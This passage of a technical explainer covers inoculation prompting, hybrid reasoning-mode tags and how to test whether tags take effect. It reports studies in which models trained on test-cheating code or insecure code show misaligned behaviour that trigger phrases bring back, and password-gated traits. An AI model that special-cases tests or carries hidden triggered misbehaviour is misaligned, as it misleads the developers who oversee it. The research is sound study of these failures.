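In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can still learn a useful skill from flawed examples. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the value expected by one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly than before training. The method also reduced toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

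Their fourth test was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Most prompts stating that the user was right reduced it, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* questions how useful this is, because inoculated models rarely both corrected the user's mistake and gave the right answer on a rebuilt version of the maths task.

### Why a constant sentence can have an effect

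These results seem to conflict with the earlier analysis, because a sentence that appears in every training example carries no conditional information.

This is probably because the model can already follow the instruction. Suppose that before this training, a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 with an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. Its loss on that answer is −ln 0.01 = 4.6 nats with the ordinary prompt and −ln 0.9 = 0.1 nats with the instruction. The lower loss means there is much less pressure to change the model's general habits. The instruction changes where training starts, but not the best result training could reach.

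Several findings support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that more strongly produced the unwanted trait before training usually worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character named Alice speaks German. After that, "You are Alice" protected the model's other personas from learning German. The sentence had no such effect without the first step.

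The wording of an inoculation prompt has to fit the trait. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about subtle coding errors worked, but a very similar one that only mentioned writing code did not, and neither did a meaningless trigger. Jia and Wu's nonsense tags worked because training gave them a meaning, whereas an inoculation prompt mostly relies on a meaning the model has already learned.

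Small changes in wording can alter a prompt's effect more than their meaning suggests. "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was clearly less effective. In the sycophancy test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that some prompts often failed to produce harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the model's safety training made it refuse. A developer should test several wordings on the original model to check that they produce the trait.

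Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may not come from the prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, also trained models with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus. In some of their seven setups, an irrelevant sentence weakened the unwanted trait too, apparently because the model had learned to behave as trained only when that sentence was present. A fixed inoculation prompt often weakened the wanted trait for the same reason. Using thousands of different wordings restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one.

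Their results varied a lot between setups, and each came from a single training run. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that prompts naming the trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, so a prompt's meaning does seem to contribute to the effect. Any test of inoculation should still include an irrelevant sentence as a control.

### How the trait returns

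Inoculation doesn't remove the trait from the model. Tan and colleagues could bring emergent misalignment back with the prompt "You are evil" and, more surprisingly, with "You write secure code".

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested it with harmless instructions. Even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. The same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

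In another test, they used a dataset that teaches a model to adopt the persona of Hitler when a prompt asks for a certain answer format. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers to prompts with that format. Most models that had the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training almost never did so when it was absent at test time, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases. The results differed greatly between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt left far fewer such triggers.

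This is a form of leakage, in which behaviour tied to one tag value appears under prompts that only resemble it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring a trait back most strongly also produce internal activations closer to those of the inoculated training prompt. Similar activations predicted the effect better than similar wording did. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that comparing activations could help find risky prompts before a model is released.

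The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Repeating this prompt at inference led to misaligned replies to general questions in 21.6% of cases when another model had written the training answers, and in 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With the self-written answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt had no measurable effect. Using self-written answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B. These results matter in practice because, as Dubiński and colleagues note, Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models.

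### Adding examples without the label

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave without the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added examples that do this in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They assumed that developers can identify a small share of clean examples, which have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The clean examples get varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait, while all the others get the inoculation prompt. The clean examples make up 5% of the data but are repeated to fill 25% of the training run.

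The sentence now carries conditional information, because answers with it differ from answers without it. The table gives average scores from 0 to 100 under a standard assistant prompt, with the wanted trait first and the unwanted trait second. All three methods used the same clean examples.

| Wanted and unwanted trait | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation | With contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
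| Introducing itself, sycophancy | 99.5, 69.2 | 93.6, 47.1 | 95.4, 22.9 |
| French, capital letters | 32.0, 83.0 | 52.9, 11.5 | 71.2, 4.7 |
| Stating its confidence, poetic style | 83.4, 67.4 | 67.9, 16.4 | 81.0, 11.4 |

The method left the unwanted trait weaker than ordinary inoculation did in all six setups that Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried. The wanted trait was usually stronger, though it fell by about 8 points in a test with financial advice. Repeating the clean examples explained only part of the gain, since the method also did better than inoculation with the same repetition.

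When choosing clean examples to give a neutral prompt, it is better to leave doubtful ones in the inoculated group. A flawed example with a neutral prompt directly teaches the model to show the trait without being asked, which raises leakage substantially, while giving a clean example the inoculation prompt by mistake changes little.

The model can still show the trait on request, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied it to a password. They trained the model to show the trait only when the inoculation prompt included the right password, and to behave well with a wrong one or none. Even the most effective wrong password produced much less of the trait than the right one. A service could delete the password from users' messages, but the researchers didn't run an automated search for other ways to bypass the protection.

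Another option is a learned token, which users can't type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared such a token with an English label. In the main tests, typing the English label brought misalignment back in 12–32% of answers from models trained with that label, but in at most 8% from models trained with the token. With the token, Qwen and Gemma kept the wanted trait, but OLMo showed it in only 15–49% of answers, compared with about 50% with the English label.

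Ordinary phrases may trigger behaviour that a model learned with a special token, even if nobody can type that token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training a model on risky advice with a quarantine token in the prompt. After that training, phrases such as "in quarantine mode" made the model more misaligned even without the token. The same phrases had no effect before the training. Filtering out the token would therefore not block every prompt that can bring the behaviour back.

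## Tags that switch reasoning on and off

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with hard problems, but it takes time and adds to the cost. Many developers therefore train hybrid models, which can write out these steps in a thinking mode or skip them in a direct mode. A few tokens in the prompt select the mode.

The table shows how the switch affects the scores of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in a family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. The scores come from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

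| Test | Thinking mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hard competition maths (AIME 2024) | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| Easier maths (MATH-500) | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| Programming problems | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Difficult user requests | 95.6 | 96.1 |

The tag matters a great deal for hard maths and programming, and hardly at all for the last two tests.

### Qwen3's two templates

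A chat template is the fixed pattern software uses to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. In Qwen3's template, every reply begins with a "think block", where the model's reasoning goes between an opening and a closing marker. In direct mode, the block is still there but empty.

| Position in the text | Thinking mode | Direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | The flag "/think", or nothing | The flag "/no_think" |
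| Start of the reply | Opening marker, reasoning, closing marker | Opening marker, closing marker |
| Rest of the reply | Answer | Answer |

Either the flag or the empty block can therefore set direct mode. If a user types the flag, the model should write the empty block itself. Alternatively, the software can start the reply with the empty block, and the model continues from there. The second method is more forceful because the model can't reason inside a block that is already closed, though it can still reason in the answer that follows.

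The Qwen team added the switch late in training. They first taught their largest models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of thinking and direct examples. The models generated the thinking examples themselves, so that this stage would not weaken their reasoning. Some of the thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. In longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random and trained the models to follow the last one. A final stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 tasks and partly rewarded the models for switching modes correctly.

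The smaller Qwen3 models learned the switch from the larger ones. They trained on the larger models' replies in both modes, then on their own replies, learning to match a larger model's probabilities. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure.

Training with two modes also gave the model an ability that the team had not trained directly. If the software cuts off the reasoning at a chosen length and inserts a sentence saying that it is time to answer, the model can answer from its unfinished reasoning. A service can use this to enforce a hard limit on reasoning length, whereas L1 had to learn to aim for a stated length.

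### Switches and effort levels in late 2026

In July 2025, ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reported that Alibaba's Qwen team had dropped its hybrid design soon after releasing it and begun training thinking and direct models separately to improve quality. The newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models include hybrids again.

| Model | What a developer can set |
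|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Thinking on or off |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking on or off, and three effort levels |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Thinking on or off |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | Five effort levels, and thinking off at the lower three |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Five effort levels, with no off switch |

The largest open Qwen3.8 model may be an exception. Its model card, reproduced in Interfaze's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, lists direct mode as an extra feature of the version Alibaba hosts.

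An effort level works like a tag with values on a scale. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the software writes the chosen value into the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B also receives its effort level as a line of text. Neither Anthropic's guide nor the Qwen3.8-27B model card explains how the developers trained the models to use these levels, so Qwen's 2025 report remains more useful for building such a switch.

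Effort levels give only loose control. Anthropic's *Effort* describes them as a behavioural signal, not a token budget, and a Claude model at low effort still thinks about problems that are hard enough. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models, as it does in Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. In Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of the visible reply, so a developer who wants a short reply has to ask for one separately.

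For some models, the effort setting overrides a written request not to reason. In Anthropic's tests, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking when effort was set to medium or above. Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level instead.

Less thinking does not always save time. The Qwen3.8-27B model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8-27B*, warns that low effort in long agent tasks can lead to failures and repeated attempts. In a cooperative game in *Sanzaru* (2026), teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and 59.7% with no limit. Limited thinking helped more teams act in time, but teams with limited thinking took slightly more wrong actions than teams with thinking off.

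Asking a model to think and then supplying an empty thought can make it less accurate than turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested this combination on several models. In Qwen3.5, it produces the same prompt as direct mode, so nothing changes. In Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, the prompt still contains an effort line or a thinking flag. These models and a related one, DiffusionGemma, were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate on images and video than with thinking properly turned off. They had probably seen few training examples in which a request to think came before an empty thought.

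### Direct answers that still reason

Even with the right template, some reasoning can leak into direct mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B left its think block empty, then wrote "Wait" in the middle of its answer and began to correct itself.

The switch still had a strong effect on this model. Across its answers to MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 83,703 times in thinking mode and 646 times in direct mode. The researchers also had another language model check direct answers from three Qwen3 models for reasoning, and it found some in 92–100% of the answers. This probably overstates how much thinking carries over into direct mode, because the judge counted any chain of reasoning in the visible answer, and direct answers to maths problems normally include worked solutions. The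 prompt in the researchers' example also told the model to "reason step by step".

To measure leakage more fairly, the researchers trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 maths examples each. One version saw only thinking examples, one saw only direct examples, and one saw a mixture of about five to four. These are the results on MATH500:

| Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average tokens |
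|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 |
| Mixed | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 |
| Direct only | Direct | 53.1% | 430 |
| Mixed | Direct | 77.4% | 2,971 |

Mixed training hardly affected thinking mode, but it made direct answers almost seven times as long. It also made them much more accurate, presumably because the model was reasoning in the answer. Users who want correct answers may welcome this, but it is a problem for developers who chose direct mode to save time.

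The amount of reasoning that leaks into direct mode is less certain than the table suggests. Another model in the same study, also trained on 80,000 mixed examples, averaged only 1,086 tokens in direct mode. The paper is inconsistent about whether the matched models started from the base or instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, and a different starting point might explain the gap. The matched comparison on AIME is also doubtful, because the mixed model's direct-mode accuracy and length are identical to those listed elsewhere for a model with different training.

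### Four training choices

Wang and colleagues identified four changes that made direct answers shorter. The table shows their effect on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, again in direct mode on MATH500.

| Change in training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From 20,000 to 140,000 examples | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
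| Twice as many direct as thinking examples (80,000) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first, then the mixture (80,000) | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

More data had the largest effect, but all the training questions were about maths, and the effect didn't carry over well to other subjects. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, direct answers still averaged 4,583 tokens after training on 140,000 examples, compared with 977 before any of this training.

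If the total number of examples stays fixed, adding direct examples lowers accuracy in thinking mode because fewer thinking examples remain. On AIME, accuracy in that mode fell from 27.7% with roughly equal shares to 25.0% with twice as many direct as thinking examples, and to 20.6% with four times as many.

Training on thinking examples first also lowered direct-mode accuracy by 11 to 19 points in the runs with up to 80,000 examples. The drop disappeared at 140,000 examples. The researchers suspect that long thinking examples dominate the training signal when they are mixed with direct examples from the start, though they did not test this. A rough calculation supports the idea. If the training answers were about as long as those of the matched models, direct examples would make up four ninths of the mixture but only about 7% of its tokens.

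The final recipe combined 140,000 examples with the two-phase order. Compared with 80,000 examples mixed from the start, it shortened direct answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reduced the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%. The larger dataset alone shortened answers to 776 tokens, so it accounts for more of the reduction in length than the two-phase order.

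The recipe did less well on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Direct answers became half as long, but their accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 60.6%, below the original instruction-tuned model's 66.3%. On questions like these, the leaked reasoning seems to have made direct answers more accurate.

### Why separate questions helped

Using different questions for the two modes helped, which seems to contradict the case for counterfactual pairs. Those pairs made the length tag work better in the headline experiment.

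The two results are compatible because the training data differed. With headlines, the pairs broke a connection between the article and the tag. Wang and colleagues took both kinds of example from the same collection of maths problems. If they divided the questions at random, a model could not predict the mode from the question in either setup, so there was no connection for pairs to break, and the tag was equally informative with or without them.

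Separate questions may help just because they add variety. With 40,000 examples, a paired dataset has about 20,000 questions and an unpaired one has about 40,000. Comparing the two designs with the same number of questions would test this explanation, but the researchers did not do so. The effect may also depend on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, separate questions changed the average response length on MATH500 by less than 5% at every data size.

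Their final recipe went back to pairs because using each question twice produced more examples from a limited collection. Pairs are also safer if the two kinds of example come from different sources, since a model could otherwise partly guess the mode from the prompt, making the flag less informative. The Qwen team, for instance, took its thinking examples from problems with answers it could check, after removing those a model could solve without reasoning. Its direct examples included creative writing and role play.

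### A separate path for each mode

In April 2026, the same research group proposed changing the architecture as well as the data. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every layer two copies of the feed-forward part, one for each mode. The software reads the tag and uses the matching copy for the whole reply, so the tag always has some effect.

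During training, each example updates the shared parts and only the copy that matches its type, thinking or direct. The model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as an ordinary one, but the computation per token stays the same because only one copy is active.

The researchers compared this design with their 2025 two-phase method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 54,000 examples. The table shows the results in direct mode.

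| Test | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: tokens | Two paths: accuracy | Two paths: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.3% | 8,665 | 44.7% | 4,101 |
| Graduate-level science | 46.0% | 2,514 | 45.9% | 736 |
| MATH500 | 83.3% | 1,040 | 82.4% | 702 |

Direct answers became much shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy. Reflection words on AIME fell from 6.0 to 0.35 per answer. Accuracy in thinking mode was 61.3%, compared with 60.0% for the ordinary model. The 9-point gain in direct mode is less certain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

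For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports an even larger gain on AIME, from 3.3% to 26.0%. The comparison may not be fair, because the ordinary model's results on two other tests are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which used different training data. Changing the dataset alone raised the two-path Qwen3 model's direct-mode accuracy on AIME from 14.0% to 44.7%.

Some leakage remained, and direct answers of 4,101 tokens are still long. Wang and colleagues suspect the attention parts, which both modes share.

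Even a model trained separately, with no thinking mode, may reason at length when nobody wants it to. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, solved 63.3% of the AIME problems before the researchers retrained it, but its answers averaged 9,932 tokens.

### How the network reads the empty block

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) traced how Qwen3 uses the empty block. The block is four tokens long, with a blank line after each marker. Information from these tokens can reach the answer only through attention.

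Attention consists of many separate units called heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and collects information from them in proportion. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. Zhu and colleagues used two techniques to find out which ones matter:

- **Attention knockout** sets a head's weights on chosen tokens to zero and rescales its other weights. The tokens stay in the prompt, but that head can no longer collect information from them. A change in the model's behaviour then shows that the connection mattered.
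- **Activation patching** runs two models, or one model with two prompts, on the same text. It replaces some activations in one run with those from the other. If the behaviour changes to match, those activations carry at least part of the difference.

To measure the effects, the researchers first had the original model read the same recorded answers in thinking mode and in direct mode. The difference between its average activations in the two modes, at a middle layer, gives a direction v. They then changed something and measured the resulting shift δ from the original direct mode:

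α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

An α of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means a movement as large as the full difference between the modes. α does not measure movement in other directions. The table gives α for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Change to direct mode | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the empty block | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Block attention to it in all heads | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
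| Block it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Block it in a random 5% of heads | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Block it in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The models therefore process the tag mainly through a small group of attention heads. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, while seven heads in the 8B model gave it at least 10%. Blocking the top 5% of heads in that model moved its word predictions 72% of the way towards thinking mode, by a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, compared with 3% for random heads.

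The tag, like a language tag, has its greatest influence on the first word of the answer, where the predictions in the two modes differ by 17 to 20 nats. On later tokens they differ by 0.02 to 0.03 nats each, which adds up to another 20 to 30 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens. The heads continue to attend to the block as the answer grows, so the tag keeps having a small effect on each token.

The knockout tests used recorded text, so they do not show that the model would start to reason at length if it wrote its own answers. The researchers came closer to showing this in a separate experiment, where they added a similarly calculated thinking direction to the activations of Qwen3-8B as it wrote in direct mode. Its answers grew from about 2,800 to 15,800 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 19% to 60%.

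### Later training can wear the boundary away

A tag that works after one stage of training may work less well after the next. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 further with reinforcement learning on maths questions, always in direct mode. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They then tested the 8B model on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two attempts at each in direct mode.

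| Measure | Direct mode before | Direct mode after | Original thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Average tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words per answer | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |
| α | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

The ranges in the last column cover all three model sizes. The smaller models changed in the same way, but less.

The boundary between the modes was probably vulnerable because every prompt in this stage had the same tag, so the tag didn't distinguish one prompt from another. The reward also didn't penalise long answers or reasoning in direct mode.

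The higher accuracy could mean that the model had learned new ways to solve problems, or that it was using the reasoning it already had in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues call the second possibility thinking leakage and tested it in several ways.

They first exaggerated the effect of training by running models with the parameters W₀ + c · ΔW, where W₀ is the original parameters and ΔW is the change from reinforcement learning. With c = 3, accuracy in direct mode reached 0.72, and no value of c raised it above thinking mode's 0.74. About half of the answers at c = 3 also contained the marker that closes a think block, although the template had already closed the block. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 direct answers. The exaggerated models typically put it 91% of the way through the text, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode.

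Next, the researchers used activation patching on the trained model as it wrote. From the original model, they calculated eight directions in each layer that capture much of the difference between the modes. These eight directions are a tiny part of the activations, which have thousands of dimensions. At every token, they replaced the trained model's activations along these directions with those of the original model:

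h_trained ← h_trained + QQᵀ(h_original − h_trained)

Here h is a layer's activations, and multiplying by QQᵀ keeps only the part along the eight directions. The rest of the activations stay unchanged. The researchers also did the reverse, putting the trained model's values into the original model.

In a new sample of answers, the original model's accuracy was 0.189 and the trained model's was 0.411. Patching lowered the trained model's accuracy to 0.244, which removed 75% of the gain. It also shortened the model's answers from about 7,000 to 4,200 tokens.

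| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight with the most variation overall | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |

This is good evidence that most of the gain depends on the difference between the modes. The shares are rough, because each condition had only 180 answers and the accuracies have standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. Patching also can't fully rule out that the model learned new skills, because it would also have disabled any new method that used the same directions.

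The change also passed through the heads that read the tag. Copying the output of just one head from the trained 8B model into the original produced 44% of the full shift towards thinking mode. That head was among the 0.2% that attended most to the empty block.

A developer who trains a hybrid model further should therefore include both modes and reward the model for keeping to the requested mode, as the Qwen team did in its final stage. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this would have prevented the leakage.

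### Why rewarding correct answers favours thinking

The reward did not mention reasoning, so the researchers looked for the cause in how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses it. For each question, the model writes five answers. A correct answer has a reward r of 1 and a wrong one has −1. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the five) / (standard deviation of the five)

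Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If only one of the five answers is correct, its advantage is +1.79 and each wrong answer's is −0.45. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, the question has no effect on training.

Zhu and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of 256 questions from the original 8B model in direct mode. They scored how closely each answer resembled thinking mode by comparing its probability under the two templates. Among answers to the same question, correct ones scored slightly higher, by 3 percentile points on average. This makes sense if an answer that checks its own work is more likely to be right.

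One training step based on these advantages raised α by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the advantages among the answers to each question, α fell by 0.0022, and when they reinforced every answer equally, it rose by only 0.0006. The push towards thinking mode therefore came from which answers earned the reward, not merely from training the model on its own text.

This evidence covers only the first step of training, and the initial push was too small to establish what drove the rest. The explanation also suggests that leakage should be weaker on tasks where extra reasoning doesn't increase the reward. Simple translation might be one, but the experiments covered only maths.

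## How to test whether a tag takes effect

To find out whether a tag works, a developer has to change the tag, keep everything else the same, and measure how the answers change. The basic test needs only the finished model, a set of prompts and a way to measure the attribute the tag is meant to control.

1. Collect at least 200 prompts from real use that were not in the training data. Remove any wording that already asks for the attribute, such as "briefly" in a test of length tags.
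2. Answer every prompt under each tag value, with no tag, and with a meaningless tag in the same format, such as "length: blicket". Use the same sampling settings throughout.
3. Measure the attribute with something other than the labeller that tagged the training data.
4. Rate the quality of each answer without showing the rater which tag produced it.
5. Report the follow rate for each value, the difference between values on the same prompts, the results for matched and mismatched tags, and the change in quality compared with no tag.

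The test needs untagged answers because a model may show the attribute without the tag. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, rewrote their test questions so that the phrasing would not hint at the target. Gemma 2 9B with no steering still scored 1.40 out of 4 for broad kinds of sentiment, though it scored 0 for narrow targets, such as using the word "hooray".

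The meaningless tag shows whether answers change just because some tag is present. A stricter control is a second model trained with the tags shuffled among the examples. Yang and colleagues made a similar control for steering vectors by computing one from randomly divided examples, so that it had no connection to the concept.

If a rule defines the attribute, as with word counts, the same program can label the data and measure the results. Using a classifier is riskier. For Chai and colleagues' search ads, the follow rate measured by the classifier was 16 points higher than the rate measured by human judges.

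A language model can judge the outputs, but people should check a sample of its ratings. Castillo and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 150 ratings. The annotators gave full marks for fluency 88 times, and the judge did so in only 15 of those cases. A judge this strict can still be used to compare two tag values if it is equally strict with both, but its scores don't show what share of the answers people would find fluent.

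### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has two length tags, "short" and "long", and a program classifies every answer as short or long. The developer tests 200 prompts.

| Tag in the prompt | Short answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 170 | 85% |
| "Long" | 90 | 45% |
| None | 120 | 60% |
| Meaningless | 122 | 61% |

The follow rate is 85% for "short" and 55% for "long", where 110 of the answers were long. Switching from "long" to "short" raises the share of short answers by 40 percentage points. The meaningless tag has almost no effect.

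Without a tag, 40% of the answers were already long, so the "long" tag raised that share by only 15 points, to 55%. The "short" tag changed it by 25 points.

If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the standard error of the 40-point difference would be

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) = 0.043

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 8.5 points either way, or 31.5 to 48.5. Using four times as many prompts would halve the interval's width.

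The samples are not independent, though, because both tags were tested on the same prompts. A paired analysis counts how each prompt behaved under both:

| | Short under "long" | Long under "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Short under "short" | 85 | 85 |
| Long under "short" | 5 | 25 |

Only the prompts whose answers differed between the tags contribute to the effect. Here b = 85 prompts changed in the intended direction and c = 5 changed in the opposite one. The effect is (b − c)/n = 80/200, which is again 40 points, but the standard error is now

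√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(90 − 32) / 200 = 0.038

The interval shrinks to about 7.5 points either way. Pairing helps when a prompt that gets a short answer under one tag also tends to get one under the other. It doesn't always help, because with the same totals, c could be as high as 30 and b as high as 110, which would make the interval 10.2 points either way.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. A program draws 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200, recalculates the effect, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If prompts have several answers each, the program should draw each prompt with all its answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

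Castillo and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare Mancelle-3B with a plain instruction to Qwen2.5-3B. Mancelle's concept score was 0.11 higher, but the interval ran from about zero to 0.23, so they treated the difference as noise.

### Why the natural tag is too easy a test

A developer might test each prompt only with the tag it would naturally carry. In the invented example, the untagged answers suggest that 120 prompts call for a short answer and 80 for a long one. The follow rates could then split like this:

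| Tag | 120 naturally short prompts | 80 naturally long prompts | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 114 (95%) | 56 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| "Long" | 38 (32%) | 72 (90%) | 110 (55%) |

Testing only tags that match a prompt's natural answer length would overstate how often tags take effect. Outputs followed matched tags in 186 of 200 cases (93%), but mismatched tags in only 47%. For the "long" tag, the rate fell from 90% on naturally long prompts to 32% on naturally short ones. The gap was smaller in the headline experiment, with 89.6% for matched tags and 64.1% for mismatched ones.

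One untagged answer is a noisy guide to what a prompt calls for. The average of several untagged answers is a better guide, as is a human-written answer if one exists.

### Measuring what else changed

A tag may produce the right attribute and still make the answer worse. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a widely used test that covers both. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts while the models answered ordinary, unrelated requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), its relevance to the request (I) and its fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

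overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, but if any of the three scores is zero, so is the overall score. This stops a method from earning a good result by repeating the concept in broken sentences. An answer that ignores the concept and one that ignores the question both get an overall score of zero, so a developer should also report the three separate scores.

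For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half of the requests and reported the score on the other half. A developer who tries several tag wordings or positions should do the same, because the one that scores best on a set of prompts probably does so partly by luck.

Testing with three scores can still miss unwanted changes. Some newer steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, but they lost that advantage when Yang and colleagues counted a wider range of unwanted changes.

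Another useful check is whether a tag changes the facts in an answer. To prepare their training data, Castillo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer questions in the style of an unrelated concept, then compared each reply with an unsteered one. Among questions with a checkable answer, 14.6% of the styled replies contradicted the unsteered reply. The styled replies were also more than three times as long at the median. A finished tag can be tested the same way, by comparing tagged answers with untagged ones.

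In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscalibration, which is changing the requested attribute by too much or too little, from side effects, which are changes to other attributes. They asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

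Suppose a text scores 0.4 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise its difficulty to 0.7 without changing its formality. The model's version scores 0.6 on both.

- **Miscalibration** is the shortfall divided by the requested change: 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33.
- **Side effects** are the unwanted change divided by the total change: 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.71.

The second figure is realistic. Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.72 when given written instructions, the lowest of the models in the main test. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had nearly as many side effects.

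A low side-effect score can also mean that the model left the text unchanged. Before extra training, a smaller Llama model did this for 13% of requests, which counts as having no side effects. Developers should therefore always report side effects alongside the follow rate.

### Comparisons that isolate the tag

The basic test can show that a tag has an effect, but not that training with tags caused it, because the tag's ordinary meaning may be enough to produce the effect. To separate these explanations, the developer needs a second model trained on the same examples for the same number of steps, but without tags.

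| Model trained | Prompt contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without tags | Tag | Does the tag's ordinary meaning explain the effect? |
| With and without tags | Plain instruction | Is a tag needed at all? |
| With tags | Tag and matching instruction | Do they work better together? |
| With tags | Tag and opposite instruction | Which one prevails? |

The instruction that a tag is compared with should be a good one. On Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues compared a fixed sentence with instructions that a language model had written for each concept. The tailored instructions raised the concept score by 0.96 points, while the fixed sentence raised it by 0.77 and also made answers less relevant. A tag that beats only a fixed sentence may not be worth training.

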